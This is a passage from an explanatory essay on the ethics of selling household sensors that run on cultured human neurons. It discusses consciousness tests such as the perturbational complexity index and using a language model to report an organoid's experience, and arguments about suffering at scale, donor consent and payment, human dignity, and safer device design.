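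Unlike these brains, the neurons in the device have working connections to the outside, which could make testing easier. Birch expects behavioural tests to become more practical once organoids have senses and muscles. In a closed loop, a tester could give the neurons a choice and see what they did. In the one-way version, the neurons' activity doesn't affect what they receive, so a tester couldn't give them a choice. If they were conscious, they would be an island in practice, even though the device sent its owner messages.

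### The perturbational complexity index

The best-developed test that does not depend on behaviour is the perturbational complexity index. Lavazza and Massimini compare it to knocking on an object and listening to the echo. The response to a pulse spreads widely and differs from place to place in a conscious brain, whereas in an unconscious one it either stays near the pulse or takes much the same form everywhere. The test was inspired by integrated information theory but is much easier to carry out than a calculation of Φ.

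*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, 2013) describes the procedure. A magnetic coil on the scalp sends a brief pulse into the cortex, and about 60 electrodes record the response over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat this at least 150 times and average the recordings, which removes most of the activity unrelated to the pulse. Software estimates where in the cortex the response arose and builds a table with a row for each location and a column for each moment. It enters a 1 wherever the pulse caused significant activity and a 0 everywhere else.

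The software then measures how well the table compresses, using the Lempel-Ziv method. It reads through the digits and starts a new piece whenever it meets a string that has not occurred before. For example, 0101010101010101 breaks into three pieces, because everything after the first two digits is repetition. The less regular 0001101001000101 is the same length but breaks into six.

A table that is nearly all 0s compresses well however varied the few 1s are, so the last step corrects for this. If *C* is the number of pieces, *L* the number of entries and *p* the fraction of entries that are 1s, then

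*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) and index = *C* × log₂ *L* / (*L* × *H*).

A large table of random digits scores about 1. If a table has 60 rows and 100 columns, and a fifth of its entries are 1s, *H* is 0.72, and a random table of this kind would break into about 345 pieces. A response that broke into 173 pieces would score 0.5.

One volunteer's results show why both the spread and the variety of the response matter. A pulse produced a score of 0.51 when the volunteer was awake. During deep sleep, the same pulse caused a brief local response, which scored 0.21. A stronger pulse activated much of the sleeping cortex, but so uniformly that the score was only 0.23. Casali's team found the following ranges in 52 people.

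| Condition | People | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| The same group in deep sleep or under anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Partly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Recently emerged from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

One sleeper scored 0.46 during a phase of sleep, then woke from it and described a dream. This is encouraging, because a dreaming person is conscious but hardly responds to the outside world.

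Larger studies support the test. In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) chose a cutoff using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. It separated the conscious from the unconscious cases perfectly, partly because the researchers had fitted it to the same people. As stronger evidence, the cutoff then identified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports that it identified 11 of 12 in a separate group.

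High scores are harder to interpret when a patient shows no signs of awareness. Casarotto and colleagues tested 43 patients in a vegetative state, and nine scored in the conscious range, as did four of 11 similar patients in the later study. These people may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the test may have been wrong, and we can't tell which from the index alone. A high score from a neural culture would be even harder to interpret, because these patients at least had human brains that had once been conscious.

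### Why the human cutoff may not apply

Lavazza and Massimini suggested that the index might be adapted to organoids. They thought that if an organoid's responses were about as complex as those in the surviving cortex of a minimally conscious patient, people should start debating whether to use such organoids in research. They left open whether anyone could calibrate the test for organoids.

Massimini later helped test the index on tissue much like that in the example device. Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, grew nine flat cultures of rat cortical neurons on arrays of about 60 electrodes. They stimulated each culture at two sites, every five seconds for ten minutes per site, then recorded the spikes and compressed the responses. Without any drug, the neurons fired in slow, synchronised bursts, much as they do in a brain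 in deep sleep. The researchers then added carbachol, which imitates one of the chemicals that keep a brain awake.

The drug broke up the bursts and raised a measure of complexity in the cultures' spontaneous activity by about 130 per cent, but the perturbational index rose by only 22 per cent. Without one unusual culture, the index's increase was 11 per cent and no longer statistically significant. The index rises by about 80 per cent in slices of real cortex given similar treatment, and roughly doubles when a person wakes from deep sleep. Colombi and colleagues suggest that the flat cultures lacked the necessary circuits. The result also shows that recording spontaneous activity isn't enough, because neurons that fire independently of one another can look complex.

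In one culture, carbachol raised the index from 0.22 to 0.35. On the human scale, this would be a change from deep sleep to minimal consciousness. Colombi and colleagues reject such comparisons, partly because the methods and physical scales differ so much. A typical magnetic coil stimulates about 8 to 12 square centimetres (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*). That is at least a hundred times the area of the electrode array in a CL1.

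The score also depends on settings the researchers choose. Colombi and colleagues divided time into steps of 5 milliseconds. *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity* describes a version for brain slices that smooths the signal and ignores any response shorter than 50 milliseconds. The two versions could easily give different scores for the same culture.

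Even if researchers agreed on standard settings, they would have nothing to calibrate the cutoff against. They know what a score of 0.5 means in a person because people can say afterwards whether they were conscious, but no neuron culture has ever reported this. Theories of consciousness might fill the gap, but nearly all of them rest on data from adults who could describe their experiences, according to *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture*. Seth told Scientific American that how confident someone was that an organoid was conscious would depend on the theory they already believed, which he called "a circularity".

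*Beyond mimicry* is more optimistic and proposes versions of the index for organoids, brain-like chips and ordinary software. It treats high, organised complexity as "clear evidence of consciousness-related processing" if the complexity also grows with task difficulty and predicts how well the system handles new cases. That claim is too strong, because a program could meet all these conditions and still feel nothing. Evidence from brains supports a link between complexity and consciousness, but extending that link to a chip or a culture assumes what the test is supposed to find out.

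### The comparison with premature babies

In 2019, Trujillo and colleagues, whose model for estimating the ages of premature babies also worked to some extent on organoids, recorded the organoids' spontaneous activity every week for ten months instead of testing responses to a pulse. *Progress of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Technologies to Understand Genetic Epilepsy* reports that firing, bursts and synchrony increased over this period, and more than in flat cultures. The organoids also developed nested rhythms, in which the phase of a slow wave affected a faster one. Drug experiments showed that both excitatory and inhibitory neurons helped produce these rhythms, so the rhythms were not just a build-up of firing.

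The model learned only from babies' recordings, using features such as how bursts alternated with quiet periods, and the researchers then gave it the same features from organoids. It could do better than chance if some of these features changed with age in the same direction in both, even if organoids and babies' brains were otherwise different. Similarly, a rule that estimates children's ages from their height might also put young trees in roughly the right order of age.

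Even if an organoid's activity closely matched a premature baby's, that would be weak evidence of experience. Some researchers doubt that a premature baby's brain activity is complex enough for consciousness. *Emergence of mature cortical activity in wakefulness and sleep* reports that premature babies may be awake for as little as 2 per cent of the time, and describes an alternating pattern of brain activity as a regular feature of their non-dreaming sleep. An organoid that switched between bursts and silence might therefore resemble a baby in non-dreaming sleep, when the baby is least likely to be experiencing anything.

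Similar patterns of activity can occur in conscious and unconscious brains. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* gives this as a reason to test how a brain responds to a pulse. The neurologist Steven Laureys and others told Scientific American that the resemblance might be a coincidence, or that organoids might be too small to measure accurately. The study is better evidence that organoids can keep developing for months than that they feel anything.

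### Testing with anaesthetics

If general anaesthetics remove experience from people, a tester could give one to the device's neurons and see what changes. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that the perturbational index collapses under general anaesthesia in rats, which cannot describe their experiences either. A similar collapse in a culture would show that the drug had disrupted the same kind of interaction between neurons.

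A fall in a culture's score under an anaesthetic would not show that the neurons had been conscious beforehand. Anaesthetics change how individual cells and synapses work, so they should alter activity in almost any neural tissue. Ether also stops a Venus flytrap, which has no neurons, from closing on an insect. Using several drugs would make the test more informative. Casali's team found similarly low scores in people given midazolam, propofol and xenon, which work in different ways, so the fall was not a side effect of one chemical. If all three lowered a culture's score at the concentrations that make people unconscious, the culture would resemble a brain in one more respect, but a tester would still need some other reason to think that it had been conscious.

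### Learned avoidance and trade-offs

In a closed loop, a tester could check whether the neurons learn to avoid a certain kind of stimulation. The Pong cultures arguably did this already, since they missed less often when a miss brought unpredictable noise. But the noise may have weakened the synapses involved in a miss without being unpleasant. Very simple nervous tissue can also learn avoidance. In 1962, the biologist Adrian Horridge reported that headless cockroaches learned to hold up a leg to avoid electric shocks. If a headless cockroach feels nothing, then learned avoidance does not prove that a culture feels anything.

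Trade-off tests are more demanding, because the animal has to weigh one thing against another. Hermit crabs, for instance, tolerate stronger electric shocks before leaving a shell of a kind they prefer. This suggests that the shock does more than trigger a reflex, and that the crab compares shocks and shells on some common scale. A tester could offer the neurons two actions, one followed by regular pulses and the other by regular pulses mixed with noise, and gradually change the amounts to see when the neurons switched actions.

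It is hard to find something that matters to the neurons and could be used in a trade-off test. A crab needs its shell whatever the experimenter thinks, but regular pulses count as a reward for the culture only because an engineer has labelled them as one. The software might also be making the trade-off instead of the neurons. A satnav weighs a toll against a longer drive without feeling anything about either, and a decoder that rescaled the neurons' activity could produce an equally sensible pattern of choices. To rule this out, the tester would need a fixed decoder and the same controls as for learning, with blocked synapses and a simulated network in place of the neurons. Even then, the result would only show that the tissue was making the trade-off, which a simple circuit might do without feeling anything.

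Failing these tests would not be strong evidence against sentience either. Birch warns that an organoid connected to muscles might show no sign of sentience only because it could not control them well enough. The neurons in the sensor would be even more limited, because they could express a preference only through the regions of the chip that the decoder was reading.

### Asking a language model to report

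The philosopher Susan Schneider says in PRISM's *Organoids, LLMs, and tests for AI consciousness, with Prof Susan Schneider* that it would be interesting to build a system from organoids, "hook it up to an LLM and have the LLM report its experience". An LLM (large language model) is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Schneider thinks machine consciousness is most likely to arise in hybrids of this kind.

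She also identifies the main problem with using one as a test. Chatbots learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so their claims to be conscious are not evidence either way. The same would apply to a chatbot connected to an organoid. If someone connected the chatbot to a barometer instead and asked how it felt, it might well describe feelings that changed with the air pressure.

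A tester could check whether the model's reports depended on the tissue by secretly replacing the spikes with random numbers or with a recording from another culture. If the reports stayed the same, the model was producing them without using the tissue's activity. If they changed, and especially if they also changed when the neurons received an anaesthetic, they contained real information about the tissue. Such information would not show that the tissue was sentient, because a thermometer also gives real information about bathwater, which feels nothing.

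Translating an organoid's spikes into words is a harder problem. When scientists train a program to work out from a brain scan what someone is looking at, they know what the person saw and can ask about it. To train a model for an organoid, they would need spikes paired with correct descriptions of what the organoid felt. Nobody has such data, and a laboratory could get it only if it already had a test for sentience. Without it, the model would base its descriptions on what people usually say. Training it only on text that never mentions feelings would reduce this problem, but would leave it with few words for describing feelings.

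A person's words come from the same brain as her experience, and the experience presumably helps to cause them. In Schneider's hybrid, the words would come from a separate program that could produce them just as fluently without the organoid. If the two parts interacted so closely that the program could no longer do this, the hybrid might be a new subject of experience, and its reports might not describe what the organoid had felt alone.

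### What a maker could measure today

The maker of the door sensor could already run a version of the perturbational index, because the chip both stimulates the neurons and records from them. Testing one site would take ten minutes at the rate Colombi and colleagues used. The base could run the test once a week, after its nightly check, though the stimulation would be a concern if the neurons could feel. That study used 750-millivolt pulses, compared with 150 millivolts for the noise after a miss in Pong, although the electrodes were different.

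The score would be most useful for comparing cultures tested in the same way. A company could see whether a new batch gave more complex responses than the last one, or whether adding thalamic tissue changed the responses. It could test each culture with its synapses intact and with them blocked, and compare it with a simulated network that fired at the same rate. It could also look for two overall states that alternated like sleep and waking, which would matter under Birch's brainstem rule. A sharp rise in complexity or such a cycle would be a good reason to stop and investigate before selling the product.

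None of these measurements would show whether an experience was good or bad. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the Pong system, distinguishes being awake and able to have experiences from what a particular experience is like. The perturbational index measures at most the first. A person in agony and a person enjoying a concert are both awake, so both should score high.

How strongly a low score counts against sentience depends on how likely the test is to detect it. The test misses few conscious patients, but nobody knows how many sentient cultures it would miss. Suppose the maker thinks a culture has a one in a hundred chance of being sentient, and the test gives a low score to every non-sentient culture and half of the sentient ones. After a low score, the chance falls only to about one in two hundred. If the test could not detect sentience in cultures, the chance would not change.

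The score could also be low because the pulse failed to produce a proper response. Casali's team warns that the index is unreliable when this happens, and it might happen if the neurons had become less responsive with use. A low score would apply only to that culture at that age, so the maker would need to repeat the test throughout the product's life and for every replacement cartridge. If all the scores were low, the maker could truthfully say that it had found none of the complex responses associated with consciousness in people, but not that it had shown the device feels nothing.

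## Moral arguments against making and selling the device

If no test can show that the door sensor feels nothing, its maker has to decide whether a risk of suffering is acceptable. Other objections would apply even if the neurons felt nothing, because they concern the person whose cells were used or the sale of human brain tissue as an appliance.

### Training with unpleasant signals

The worry about suffering is greatest when a maker trains the neurons through feedback, as in the Pong experiment, where random pulses followed each miss. The free energy principle inspired that penalty. Mark Solms, one of the scientists who look for feeling in the brainstem, has worked with Friston to extend the principle into a theory of feeling. He proposes that a creature feels displeasure when uncertainty rises and it moves away from the state it needs to maintain, and pleasure when it moves back.

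In *Playing Brains*, the ethicists Stephen Milford, David Shaw and Georg Starke apply this theory to the Pong cultures. If Solms is right, the noise after a miss might work as a training signal because it is unpleasant. They also use conditions for suffering from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has called for a worldwide moratorium on creating artificial beings that might suffer. He thinks a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself that makes an experience its own, has preferences that can be frustrated, and cannot step back from the bad state that results.

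Milford and colleagues doubt that a million neurons are complex enough for consciousness, but think later systems might be. They suggest that the culture could have a rudimentary self-model, because it adapted, and self-models seem to help organisms adapt. On Solms's theory, prediction errors would make some of its states bad. The ability to step back from a bad state takes extra computation and seems to have evolved rarely, so they see no reason to think the neurons have it. They conclude that the experiment provides no clear evidence of suffering but does not rule it out. Until researchers agree on how to measure consciousness, they want limits on the number and types of neurons used in experiments, and on the purpose and length of those experiments.

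Adaptation is weak evidence of a self-model, because a learning thermostat also adapts. Solms's theory also supports the argument less than it seems to, since the culture has no brainstem tissue and regulates nothing. Someone who accepts the whole theory should worry more about the assembloid device, which contains midbrain tissue, than about a flat culture.

Kagan also told Savulescu and colleagues that neurons evolved to process information, so leaving them unstimulated, as laboratories all over the world do, is less natural than stimulating them. This may be a good reason to think cultures are healthier with some input. But input that is natural for the cells could still be unpleasant if the culture were sentient, and a burst of random noise after each mistake is not especially natural.

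Kagan, Duc and colleagues object to taking precautions where there is no evidence of consciousness in their longer reply, *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* (2022). They compare flat cultures to hydrozoans (simple relatives of jellyfish) and the most complex organoids to arthropods (such as insects and crabs). Most countries give arthropods little or no legal protection. The comparison is reasonable as a rough measure of complexity, but weak protection is no evidence that arthropods cannot suffer. If hermit crabs weigh electric shocks against the quality of their shells, treating an organoid like a crab would mean taking some care with it.

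A one-way sensor avoids part of this problem, because its maker trains only the decoder and does not have to penalise the neurons. If the neurons could feel, another worry would remain. Burkett (2022), in *Sentience and the Morality of Lab-Grown Brains*, considers a being created only to play Pong for hours. It would have no real pleasure, even if it felt no real pain, and Burkett thinks it would be wrong to inflict such a life on anyone. He does not think the Pong experiment did this, because he doubts that the cultures had feelings. A sentient culture in the door sensor would receive little except pulses about visitors and milk, and nobody would know how to make its life better.

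### Two million cultures a year

A risk that seems tolerable in one laboratory may look different in a mass-market product. Suppose that a company keeps one million sensors running and replaces each culture every six months. It then uses two million cultures a year. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient cultures is

2,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 2,000 a year.

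The answer depends on the guessed probability. A chance of one in ten gives 200,000, and a chance of one in a million gives two. Nobody has a method for telling a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million, so the result is imprecise.

The expected number also doesn't show how the risk is spread. If each of the two million cultures had an independent chance of being sentient, the number of sentient cultures would nearly always be within about 100 of 2,000. But the company would grow all its cultures in the same way, perhaps from one person's cells. Most of the uncertainty is about whether this type of tissue can feel at all, and the answer would be much the same for every unit. All three assumptions in the table give an expected number of 2,000.

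| Assumption | Likely result in a year | Unlikely result |
|---|---|---|
| Each culture has its own one in a thousand chance | About 2,000 sentient cultures | None, with a chance so small that it can be ignored |
| There is a 1 per cent chance that this type of culture can be sentient, and if it can, one in ten is | None (99 per cent) | About 200,000 (1 per cent) |
| There is a 0.1 per cent chance that every culture is sentient | None (99.9 per cent) | Two million (0.1 per cent) |

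The second and third assumptions are more realistic than the first. The company would therefore most likely harm no cultures, but would run a small risk of harming an enormous number. Finding and discarding a few bad cartridges would not remove that risk. But one discovery about the type of tissue could settle the matter for every unit, which is a reason to do the research before sales begin.

Total suffering also depends on how much of each sentient culture's existence is unpleasant, not only on the number of cultures. A closed-loop sensor might detect ten visitors a day, recognise 83 per cent of them, and deliver four seconds of noise to its neurons after each mistake. That would be about seven seconds of noise a day, or 21 minutes in six months. If the noise were the only unpleasant thing in their lives, 2,000 sentient cultures would have about 29 days of bad experience in total over those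 six months, compared with 1,000 years if they found their whole existence unpleasant.

A defender of the device could point out that the same reasoning would also count against selling ordinary electronics. If each phone had a one in a million chance of being sentient, a company that sold a billion phones would expect to sell a thousand sentient ones. Most people would take this as a reason to distrust the calculation. Birch's standard for sentience candidates avoids the problem by requiring evidence first. A flat culture with a one-way signal does not yet meet that standard, but if a later model did, the size of the market would matter a great deal.

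### Opposing an industry before it exists

Some opponents call the commercial use of possibly conscious tissue for computing "brain farming", by analogy with factory farming. They can accept that present cultures probably feel nothing, but they argue that an industry soon acquires investors, customers and political influence, and that competition favours companies that spend nothing on welfare. If later cultures turned out to be sentient, it might be too late to stop. So they want limits while the industry is small, and one proposal is a global moratorium on the wide sale of machines like the CL1. They also hope such limits would set a precedent for other artificial minds, because people can imagine suffering more easily in living tissue than in software.

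The analogy is convincing about politics, since a product that few people depend on is easier to restrict. It is less convincing about the moral facts, because nearly everyone regards a caged hen's nervous system and behaviour as signs of feeling, and the neurons in a cartridge may never develop anything comparable. A broad ban on sales would also affect the drug researchers who now buy these machines.

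Harris (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, fears that speculation of this kind distracts from managing existing risks, such as contaminated cultures and mixed-up cell lines. Harris accepts that speculative ethics can be useful if it stays tied to the evidence and specifies early warning signs. Thomas Hartung, who works on biocomputing at Johns Hopkins University, says in *Biocomputing* that the experiments are still far from producing anything relevant to ethicists. An ethicist nevertheless attends all of his laboratory's meetings, so that discussion can start before a problem arises.

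These positions are compatible with opposing the sale of a household device until the company has published which findings would make it stop selling the device, such as a sleep-wake cycle in the tissue. Buyers would lose very little by waiting, because they can already get a door camera with an ordinary chip.

### Medical and household purposes

People accept risks for a new medicine that they would not accept for a gadget. Kagan and colleagues defend neuron cultures largely on medical grounds, arguing that organoids have already led to important findings and that restricting them would prolong experiments on monkeys and rodents. These arguments do not apply to a consumer device such as a sensor that detects spoiled milk.

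Discover Magazine's *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma* (2023) describes a trade-off in brain research that the law professor Henry Greely has written about. A substitute for a brain has to resemble one to be useful, but closer resemblance makes it harder to justify using it. A researcher studying epilepsy might have to face this dilemma, but the maker of the door sensor would be choosing to face it to recognise a lodger more reliably.

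In a commentary published alongside Kagan's, Alice Chinaia and Andrea Lavazza similarly distinguish between kinds of research. They see a utilitarian case for grafting human organoids into animals, because it helps scientists study blood supply and possible transplants. They say that case can hardly be made for connecting organoids to non-living things.

Cortical Labs has faced this objection about its Doom demonstration. Kagan told the journalist Terry Barnes that the company questions itself rigorously to make sure its work serves the greater good. Barnes (2026), in *The disembodied brain cells playing video games*, sympathises with the argument but asks what playing Doom has to do with the greater good. One answer is that a game can test a system that later helps in drug research. That is a fair defence of a demonstration, but the maker of a household sensor could not use it, because the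 sensor is a finished product and not a step towards something more important.

Some people may need a device that others would find merely convenient. Someone who cannot smell might need a warning about gas, and someone with dementia might be safer if a device recognised the people at the door. These are good reasons to make such a sensor, but they would support using living neurons only if the neurons did the job clearly better than an ordinary chip.

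### The comparison with an ox

The comparison with an ox pulling a cart helps the maker in one respect, because almost everyone thinks an ox can suffer, while the device's neurons probably feel nothing. Someone who accepts using oxen for work therefore needs a reason to forbid the device. That the neurons work for their owner is not enough of a reason by itself, since the ox does too.

But the ox also has a life outside its work. It can graze, rest and keep company with other cattle, and its owner knows roughly what it needs. The farmer may have no other way to move a heavy load. People who can afford a tractor have less excuse for working an animal hard, and the same applies to people buying a door sensor, who can already get one without neurons.

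Lavazza also argues, in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, that it would be wrong to treat an organoid purely as a means if it could suffer, even if it was not a person in the full sense. He adds that the wrong would be worse because people had made the organoid specifically to be an instrument. Burkett discusses a stricter version, based on Kant, that applies only to self-aware beings and so does not seem to apply to the Pong cultures.

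A maker could reply that breeders produce sheepdogs for a purpose and many sheepdogs live well, and that the culture would never have existed without the product. These replies show that making something for a purpose need not wrong it. But they do not justify creating a life with more bad in it than good, and the maker of a sentient culture could not tell whether it was creating such a life.

### Replacing a cartridge

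Replacing a cartridge at least twice a year means letting a culture die each time. If the culture cannot feel, its death does not wrong it, any more than discarding a dish of skin cells wrongs the cells. Some people might still think that human brain tissue deserves more respect than ordinary waste, either for the donor's sake or simply because it is human brain tissue. A more practical concern is the donor's privacy, since every used cartridge contains the donor's complete genome and a stranger could recover that genome from a cartridge in a household bin.

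Even if the culture is sentient, ending its life may not be seriously wrong. *Playing Brains* describes the philosopher Joshua Shepherd's view that consciousness may have no value in itself, and that what matters is the kind of experience and psychology it makes possible. On this view, a person's death is a great loss partly because a person can have so many valuable experiences. A culture that felt only a faint smell now and then would lose very little by dying. A culture that enjoyed its regular pulses would lose more, and death would be a relief for one in constant distress.

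Lavazza also distinguishes between using a being and ending its existence. Doctors do not use patients in a vegetative state as experimental subjects, although some philosophers and bioethicists think it can be legitimate to let them die. Someone could similarly think it wrong to use a sentient culture but not wrong to switch it off, though this would not justify the company in making another.

How the culture died might matter more than the death itself. If an owner went on holiday and forgot to replace the medium, the neurons could decline for days. The base unit could instead release a small dose of anaesthetic, stored in each cartridge, before stopping the pump. This would be a modest precaution, though nobody could confirm that it spared the neurons any suffering.

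### The donor's consent

A donor has a moral claim against the company whether or not the neurons feel anything. Most people who give blood or skin for research expect it to help with disease, and few would imagine their cells being used to recognise visitors in a stranger's home.

According to Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate*, a July 2026 article in Nature argued that present consent procedures do not make clear that donated cells might end up in brain-based computers, including commercial ones. Many tissue collections rely on broad consent, in which a donor agrees to future research not yet specified. Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores* (2026) gives the Nature article's example of a person who donates tissue for cancer research and does not expect it to become part of a computer.

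The Nature article recommends three options, in order of preference. Researchers should first try to create new stem cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing. If they can't, they should ask earlier donors for renewed consent. If neither is possible, an independent ethics committee should decide whether they may use existing cells. The third option matters because some donors of old samples can't be identified or contacted. That justification is much weaker for a consumer product, since a company with years to develop one has time to find a willing donor.

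Savulescu and colleagues compare the issue to the case of Henrietta Lacks, an African-American woman whose cells medical and commercial researchers used extensively without her knowledge or consent. Her case shows how valuable one person's cells can be to others. Unlike Lacks, the donors in the Nature article agreed to some research, though they may not have foreseen this kind.

The article's own comparison, with the Havasupai people of the United States, fits better. In the 1990s, members of the tribe gave blood for research on diabetes. They later learned that researchers had also used it to study ancestry and mental illness, and a legal dispute followed. People who put donated tissue to a new use can wrong the donors without physically harming them, by ignoring the donors' reasons for agreeing.

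Some evidence suggests that potential donors care about how their cells are used. *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* reports that many people in a survey opposed broad consent. The researchers deliberately emphasised that an institution might make brain organoids from the cells without telling the donor. This may have increased the opposition, but people can object to a use only if they know about it. *The ethics and economics of organoid commercialization* reports that earlier studies found reservations about commercial involvement in organoid research, including concern about profiting from donated tissue. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, Greely said that particularly controversial areas need more than blanket consent.

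Kagan agrees that fully informed consent is paramount and that donors should be able to negotiate compensation. According to Barnes, Cortical Labs grows its neurons from the blood of "eager" donors, including the company's founder. Barnes says some other companies buy material whose donors probably do not know how it is used, but he does not name them.

Even explicit consent would raise a problem, because stem cells made from a single blood donation can multiply for decades. *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* notes that donors consent once although research on their cells can continue indefinitely, and presents ways to keep donors involved. A company could tell donors about each new product and stop making cultures from the cells of anyone who withdrew, but it would have more difficulty recalling a million sensors already in people's homes.

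### Paying the donor

It is hard to decide how much to pay a donor because one donor could supply the whole market. If a company paid the donor $200 and used two million cultures in the first year, the donor would receive a hundredth of a cent per culture. A royalty of one dollar per cartridge would pay the donor $2 million a year for a blood sample.

The small fee looks exploitative compared with the company's income, but a large royalty may not be fair either. Almost any healthy adult could have supplied the cells, and laboratory workers did most of the work that made them valuable. A donor would have a stronger claim if her neurons performed unusually well. Savulescu and colleagues wonder whether companies might seek out cells from exceptionally clever people, or make limited editions from the tissue of a dead genius such as Albert Einstein. The donor's fame might sell the product, but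 there is no evidence that such neurons would recognise a lodger any better, and a flat culture preserves nothing of the donor's knowledge or brain structure.

A donor can consent to the use of her cells and be paid for them, but if the resulting culture could suffer, she could not consent to that suffering on its behalf.

### Human dignity and other species

Many people would feel uneasy about human neurons in an appliance even if the donor had agreed and the neurons felt nothing. Burkett discusses this unease as an example of what the philosopher Leon Kass called the "wisdom of repugnance", the idea that disgust can be a sign of something morally important. Burkett does not treat disgust as an argument in itself. People have felt disgust at practices that turned out to be harmless, so anyone who relies on it has to explain what is morally wrong.

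One possible argument against selling the device is that it commodifies human tissue, treating it as merely an item to buy and sell. A company that advertised human brain tissue as a component might encourage people to think of human bodies as raw material. This objection concerns people's attitudes, so it applies whether or not the culture has interests. The evidence for such an effect is uncertain. Laboratories already buy human cell lines, and this has not obviously changed how people treat one another, but laboratory supplies are less visible than a product in people's homes.

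Another argument is that human tissue has a special moral status. *Playing Brains* cites three considerations that influenced the British committee that gave embryos special status after 14 days: their human origin, their potential to feel pain, and their potential to become an individual human being. Milford and colleagues say the Pong culture arguably meets the first two, since it contains human neurons and responds to stimuli. Their claim about pain is doubtful, because something can respond to a stimulus without having the potential to feel pain. The culture also doesn't meet the third, since it has no prospect of becoming a person.

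Kagan and colleagues deny that a collection of cells deserves more protection than a much more complex animal just because the cells are human. They also point out that human neurons only slightly outperformed mouse neurons at Pong, which gives no reason to think the two differ in kind. They are right about suffering, because if 800,000 human neurons could suffer in a dish, the same number of mouse neurons probably could too.

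Using mouse neurons would avoid the problems of donor consent and human dignity, but Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023) warn in *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that taking neurons directly from animals means killing more animals as production grows. Even if one mouse embryo supplied ten cultures, two million cultures a year would require 200,000 embryos. A company could avoid this by growing neurons from mouse stem cells, as Koniku planned to do, but the device would still raise the same concern about suffering as one made with human cells.

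Insect cells generally grow at around room temperature, so a device using insect neurons would need less heating. A loose culture of these neurons would raise no more concern about sentience than a loose culture of mouse cells. An intact insect brain would be a worse choice, because it has the organisation that makes it plausible that flies and bees can feel. Most people care less about insects than about mice, so a company might find a device with an insect brain easier to sell than one with cultured mouse cells, even though the insect brain would be more likely to suffer.

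### The case for building

In one of the fuller defences of this technology, Kagan, Savulescu and colleagues argued in 2023 that scientists could test medicines on neurons connected to computers and see how the tissue processes information, which ordinary cultures do not show. Scientists could use cells from patients with diverse ancestry, or from the patient who needed the medicine. Such tests might also reduce the number of animals that suffer in experiments. Kagan declares that he works for Cortical Labs, owns shares in it and is an inventor on related patents. These interests are a reason to check his estimates of the benefits, but not to reject the argument.

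The paper supports its case with the subsidiarity principle, under which researchers should use the subject with the lowest moral status that is suitable for their question. A neural culture is therefore preferable to a monkey if either would do. By the same principle, an ordinary chip is preferable to neurons in the door sensor, unless someone thinks the chip is at least as likely to be sentient.

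Kagan and colleagues also defend the technology on energy grounds. They compare the brain's 20 watts with the K supercomputer's 9.9 million, and argue that moving even a small share of computing to living neurons could help to limit climate change. This might become true of large systems, but it doesn't support the household device, whose life support would use far more energy than a chip that recognised the same faces.

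Consumer sales could plausibly pay for better pumps and cheaper cultures, which hospitals and drug researchers could then use. But a company could pursue the same improvements by selling to laboratories, where the neurons would at least have a medical purpose.

The paper also prefers "anticipatory governance", in which researchers consult the public and adjust the rules as evidence arrives, to strict precaution. This is partly because researchers may need to develop the technology to learn which measurements matter. *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States*, by Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues, develops this approach into a research plan. Scientists would start with very simple cultures, add complexity step by step, and record where each proposed marker of consciousness appears.

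Kagan and colleagues give the example of criticality, a balance between order and disorder in neural activity that some scientists have linked to consciousness. They argue that criticality cannot be a sufficient marker of consciousness because it also appears in flat cultures of neurons that play Pong. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the cultures not being conscious, and someone who was unsure about that could not use them to rule out the marker.

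*Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* (McKeown, 2023) describes a dilemma in trying to distinguish conscious organoids from non-conscious ones, since finding the boundary would seem to require making some conscious ones. Moving in small steps would limit the harm in a laboratory, where scientists could stop after a few cultures, but not if a million units were sold at each step. *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* (Koplin and Savulescu, 2020) accepts that organoids might one day become conscious and proposes a moral framework for research on them, so one can support the technology and still want firm limits on it.

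### Designing for a lower risk

A maker could design the device to weaken several of these objections. Each design choice has a drawback, and some remove the features that made neurons attractive.

| Design choice | Concern it reduces | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Train only the decoder, with no penalties for the neurons | Suffering during training | The neurons may not learn anything |
| Use a flat culture that controls neither its camera nor its oxygen | Sentience in general | The device has less advantage over a chip |
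| Use no more neurons than the task needs | The amount of tissue at risk | A small number does not rule out feeling |
| Start a new cell line with explicit consent | Use of cells against a donor's wishes | It takes time and money, and does nothing for the culture |
| Use mouse stem cells | Donor consent and human dignity | The chance of suffering stays about the same |
| Release an anaesthetic before disposal, and take cartridges back | Distress at the end, and exposure of the donor's genome | Nobody can confirm that the anaesthetic helps |
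| Publish findings that would halt sales | Commercial pressure to ignore bad news | It works only if outsiders can check the tests |

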